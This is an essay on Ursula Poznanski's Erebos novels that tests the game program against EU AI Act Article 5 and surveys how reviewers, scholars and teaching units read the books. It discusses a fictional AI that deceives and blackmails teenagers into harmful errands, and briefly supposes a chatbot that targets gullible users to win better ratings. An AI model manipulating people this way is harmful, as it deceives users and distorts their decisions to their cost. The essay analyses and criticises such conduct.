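Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulative AI. The first book is set in London, which is now outside the EU, and no court could punish McVay, but his program can still be checked against the article's wording.

Article 5(1)(a) has four main parts, and the errand with the Jaguar meets them all:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The program disguises preparations for a murder as part of a game.
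2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. Nick cannot make one without knowing what the photograph is for.
3. People therefore decide something that they would not otherwise have decided. Nick would hardly have helped if he had known about the murder.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, either to them or to somebody else. Ortolan ends up with a bullet wound.

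The word "purposefully" is easy to apply to McVay but harder to apply to software that learned to manipulate on its own. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, proposes that a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This test would distinguish systematic manipulation from an accident without requiring a humanlike mind. On this reading, the ban could also cover a chatbot that seeks out gullible users because they give better ratings.

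Brynne's bargain fits the first ban less well, because she knows what she is agreeing to. Article 5(1)(b) may cover it instead, since it applies even when the influence is not hidden. It bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Being in love is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, so a court would have to find that the offer worked on Brynne because she was so young.

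The adult Nick of *Erebos 3* would have more trouble. He is short of work and money, but probably not poor enough to count as economically vulnerable under the Act, which gives extreme poverty as an example. The blackmail is also quite open. His best case might rest on the bad reviews, which mislead the bakery into cancelling so that Nick loses the job, because the law also counts harm to someone other than the person deceived.

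## How reviewers, scholars and teachers have read the books

Most people who have written about the *Erebos* novels treat them as books about computer games, and they warn most often about addiction. They mention surveillance and artificial intelligence much less. In five English-language reviews, twenty German press quotations and three lesson units, nobody connects the program with recommender systems.

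| Danger named | English-language reviews of *Erebos*, 2012 (5) | German press quotations on the sequels (20) | Lesson units on *Erebos* (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive games | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Blurred or lost reality | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Surveillance or profiling | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommender systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The German figures are the weakest because they come from quotations of only a sentence or two, which the publisher, Loewe, chose to sell the books. A critic may have written at length about AI in a review that Loewe quotes only for its praise of the plot.

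### Reviews

The English translation came out in 2012 with the subtitle *It's a Game. It Watches You*, but most reviewers were more interested in the game than in its surveillance of players. In *School Library Journal*, the Seattle librarian Hayden Bass wrote that the "addicted players" generally do as the game tells them. *Publishers Weekly* called the game "insidiously addictive". In *It's a game, it's a book—it's Erebos!*, a post on the Canadian magazine *Geist*'s website, Osborne assumed that players get hooked and joked about belonging to a generation that thinks computer games are evil and books are good.

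Two reviewers came close to the subject of AI without using the term "artificial intelligence". Jonathan Hunt wrote that the game "seems to have a mind of its own", and the *Publishers Weekly* reviewer found it so complex that it might be alive. Both meant to describe an eerie story. Only *Kirkus Reviews* pointed out the profiling, noting that the Messenger knows a startling amount about Nick from the start and offers him incentives to stay at his computer.

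The reviewers disagreed about the ending. *Publishers Weekly* liked the "surprisingly personal vendetta" behind the game, while Bass found the explanation of the game's origins disappointing. Bass gave no reason, but the game seems uncanny until it turns out to be McVay's means of revenge, and a reader who has spent 400 pages wondering about its purpose may feel cheated to learn that it was only carrying out his.

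German critics often described the first book in terms of violence. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, Thomas Schoos of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* summed up its themes as loss of reality, computer games and *Amoklauf*, a killing rampage. About fifteen years later, Sabine Janssen of the *Rheinische Post* listed almost the same themes for *Erebos 3*: gaming addiction, loss of reality and *Amoklauf*. Loewe Verlag's *Erebos 3* page quotes her and three other critics, none of whom mentions AI, although Loewe sells the book as an AI thriller.

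Germans use *Amoklauf* mostly for school shootings. After the shootings in Erfurt in 2002 and Winnenden in 2009, politicians and newspapers argued about whether violent games were partly to blame, and a 2010 novel about pupils, a computer game and a gun was easy to read as part of that argument. But the word fits the first book poorly, because a rampage is a more or less random attack, and the players who go after Ortolan are carrying out someone else's plan against one particular victim.

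The reviews of *Erebos 2* pay more attention to technology. In one of the sixteen that Loewe Verlag quotes, Rolf Brockschmidt of *Der Tagesspiegel* found the novel's technical possibilities thought-provoking and asked, "What can AI really do?" Tilman Spreckelsen of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* compared Poznanski to Jules Verne because she takes existing technology and thinks it one step further. That description fits the app that follows Nick by GPS and cannot be removed, but the program's near-certain knowledge of people's fears and desires is more than one step beyond existing technology.

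In these quotations, the women's magazine *Brigitte*, the teenage magazine *Popcorn* and *Magazin Schule* all praise *Erebos 2* by calling the book itself addictive. Andrea Kachelrieß of the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* says that readers devour its 36 chapters like crisps from an opened bag.

Loewe's marketing has meanwhile come to deal more directly with data. In its description of the paperback edition of *Erebos 2*, Loewe says that the program accesses personal data and manipulates players' lives. But the back cover of the first book already advertised a game that "watches you" and "wants to kill".

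### Addiction or artificial intelligence?

Sriwarakan, who teaches comparative literature at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, has written the fullest scholarly reading. The article opens with two warnings about AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute at Cambridge, warns that more powerful and general systems could cause catastrophes through accidents or misuse. The physicist Stephen Hawking feared that AI would redesign itself faster and faster until humans, held back by slow evolution, could no longer compete.

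Hawking's warning has little to do with the novel, because the program never outgrows the plan McVay gave it. The Cambridge institute's idea of misuse fits very well, but Sriwarakan does not return to it. Sriwarakan reads McVay as a ghost. Erebos is a Greek name for darkness and for part of the underworld. Writers often give ghosts a power they lacked in life. McVay could not defend himself against Ortolan in court, so he hands his will to an AI and takes revenge from inside the game.

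From there the argument turns to game addiction:

1. The adults fail first. Ortolan puts himself above the law, and McVay, who may have been depressed, forgets that he is also a husband and father.
2. The game offers teenagers freedom. They can choose a new body, name and profession, and do things that would be crimes outside it. Sriwarakan counts this as a benefit, since it relieves the pressure of everyday rules.
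3. Players then lose control. They sleep too little, get headaches, skip school and think about the game all day, much like people addicted to drugs or gambling.
4. They identify so strongly with their characters that they deny their real selves, which allows the program to direct them to commit violence.
5. Nick breaks free when Jamie nearly dies and he recognises what the game does to people. Others can do the same.

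For the fourth step, Sriwarakan cites a 2020 study of AI-enabled crime by King, Aggarwal and colleagues, who warn that AI can gain people's trust and so leave them open to manipulation. This warning describes the Messenger well, but it isn't a theory of addiction, because a person can trust a program and follow its instructions without being addicted to it.

The novel does not support the fourth step very well either, since only Helen behaves as the theory predicts. Nick is as attached to the game as anyone but still refuses to poison Mr Watson, Brynne acts to get a date, and Rashid gives up as soon as Nick reasons with him.

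Sriwarakan reads Helen as mentally ill, with delusions that the final order brings to the surface, but admits that she had shown no strange behaviour at school. Stenzel (2010), in *Unterrichtsmaterialien zu Ursula Poznanski*, a teaching guide for Loewe, explains her more simply. Helen is lonely, other pupils tease her, and her success in the game makes up for it. On this reading, the program could choose Helen because she had little to lose outside the game, which the whole school could see, and it did not need to detect a hidden illness.

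The hopeful conclusion is based on what the players do afterwards. Adrian, who has more reason than anyone to hate Ortolan, asks Helen to let him go. When the players meet at the youth centre, they agree to collect evidence against Ortolan and leave his punishment to the courts. Sriwarakan sees them as the hope of a society whose adults have failed it.

Those failures go beyond McVay and Ortolan. Parents let their children do as they like and believe them when they say they are doing homework. The school waits for a copy of the disc to give the police as evidence. The youth centre, which might have offered teenagers something better to do, matters only once the game is over. Sriwarakan therefore wants families, schools and communities to act before a crisis, which is more practical than hoping that each player will see through the game alone, since Nick did so only after a near-fatal accident.

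The sequels fit this argument less well. In them, Nick recognises the danger at once but has to play anyway because the program threatens his livelihood. Sriwarakan's article appeared two years after *Erebos 2* but deals only with the first book.

Other scholars have written about different dangers. Sriwarakan summarises a 2015 master's thesis by Larissa von Kleist, who compared *Erebos* with Cornelia Funke's *Inkheart* and *Inkspell*, fantasy novels in which people travel into and out of books. Funke's characters enter the other world in person, while Nick enters the game only through an avatar, but all of them forget the real world, and danger follows them back into it. The full title of a research paper by Monavcheva, shortened here to *Erebus in the Lives of Young People as a Result of Manipulation*, names AI as the means of manipulation.

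### What research says about gaming and violence

Sriwarakan points out that the World Health Organization recognised gaming disorder as an illness in 2018. Its definition is narrower than the everyday word "addiction". A person must have lost control over gaming, put it before other interests and continued despite the harm, with serious disruption to their life, normally for at least a year. Nick meets several of these criteria, but he has been playing for only weeks.

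The disorder is also fairly rare. In *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (2021), Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues combined 53 studies from 17 countries and estimated that about 3% of people have it, or about 2% counting only the studies with better samples. At Nick's school, nine of the seventeen basketball players miss practice. If a real game had that effect on half a team, its design would be a more likely explanation than such a rare disorder.

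The evidence on violent games is weaker than Sriwarakan suggests. Sriwarakan cites a 2009 study by Möller and Krahé of 295 Germans aged 13 to 16, in which those who spent more time on violent games became more aggressive. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, combined 28 studies that followed about 21,000 young people over time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between violent games and later aggression was 0.06, and the better studies tended to find a weaker link. The three researchers consider this too small to matter in practice, though others disagree.

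These studies test whether violence on the screen makes players more aggressive, but the program does harm by ordering players to do specific things to specific people. Nick stabs opponents in the arena night after night and remains a gentle boy. A program could give the same kind of orders in a nonviolent game, such as one about farming.

### Lessons on the novel

Teachers have mostly read the books as stories about addiction. Stenzel's course for pupils of about 12 to 14 has ten units, most of them on reading skills. Pupils draw scenes from the game, mark its locations on a map of London and put up two timelines, one above the other, to compare events in the game with events at school.

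Further activities deal with responsibility and addiction. Pupils can stage the trial of the players who ended up in court, with indictments, closing speeches and a verdict. They can write an addiction diary for Helen, explaining what drew her further and further in. They can also discuss whether gaming addiction can be prevented and, if so, how. Stenzel is not against games. She stresses that the novel never condemns them wholesale and that Nick plays because the game is fascinating, not because his life lacks something.

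One task comes closer to the program's real method. Pupils list every errand they know or suspect the Messenger has given, and add to the list as they read. The program's rules prevent players from compiling such a list, and a class that does it carefully may see the plan before Nick does. A teacher could then ask what the program must know about each player to choose the errand, but Stenzel does not set that question. In 2010 she thought such a quick-witted game was not technically possible, adding "yet?" in brackets.

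The teaching guide to the English edition of Poznanski's novel focuses more on power. One of its ten discussion questions is whether playing Erebos is like being in a cult, and why only school pupils were chosen. Another is whether Nick can really end the game at any time, as the dead man assures him, and what stops him. The last is whether the players were willing accomplices or McVay's puppets, and whether they should answer for the orders they carried out. The guide also suggests that psychology classes study techniques for manipulating people. It doesn't mention persuasive design or AI, though all of this would work well in a lesson on either.

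RAAbits Deutsch/Literatur's *Ursula Poznanski* (2018) offers fourteen lessons for years 7 to 9, in which pupils write inner monologues, act out scenes and discuss the benefits and dangers of online role-playing games. They also discuss copyright, an unusual topic that suits a story about a stolen game. The unit discusses data that make people transparent to others, but only in connection with *Layers*, another of Poznanski's thrillers. Pupils who read only *Erebos* would not learn from the unit that the program in that novel also uses data about people.

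*Ursula Poznanski* (Lison and Standke, 2025), a newer book for teachers, covers Poznanski's work as a whole. Its introduction says the three *Erebos* novels are about computer games that manipulate reality and about the misuse of technology. "Misuse" is the right word for the first book, and it puts the blame on people, while the addiction reading tends to put it on games or the teenagers who play them.

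Four chapters deal with teaching *Erebos*. Johannes Krause writes about its virtual world, and Yvonne Hörmann about a method for helping pupils understand literature. Thomas Küpper writes about computer games and *Normalismus*, the literary scholar Jürgen Link's term for how modern societies measure people against statistical averages. Only Johannes Thiele's chapter has AI in its title, and it looks at how teachers can use AI to produce text, pictures and music in lessons on the novel. Loewe now advertises the paperback of *Erebos 2* by promising that its books are "guaranteed without AI".
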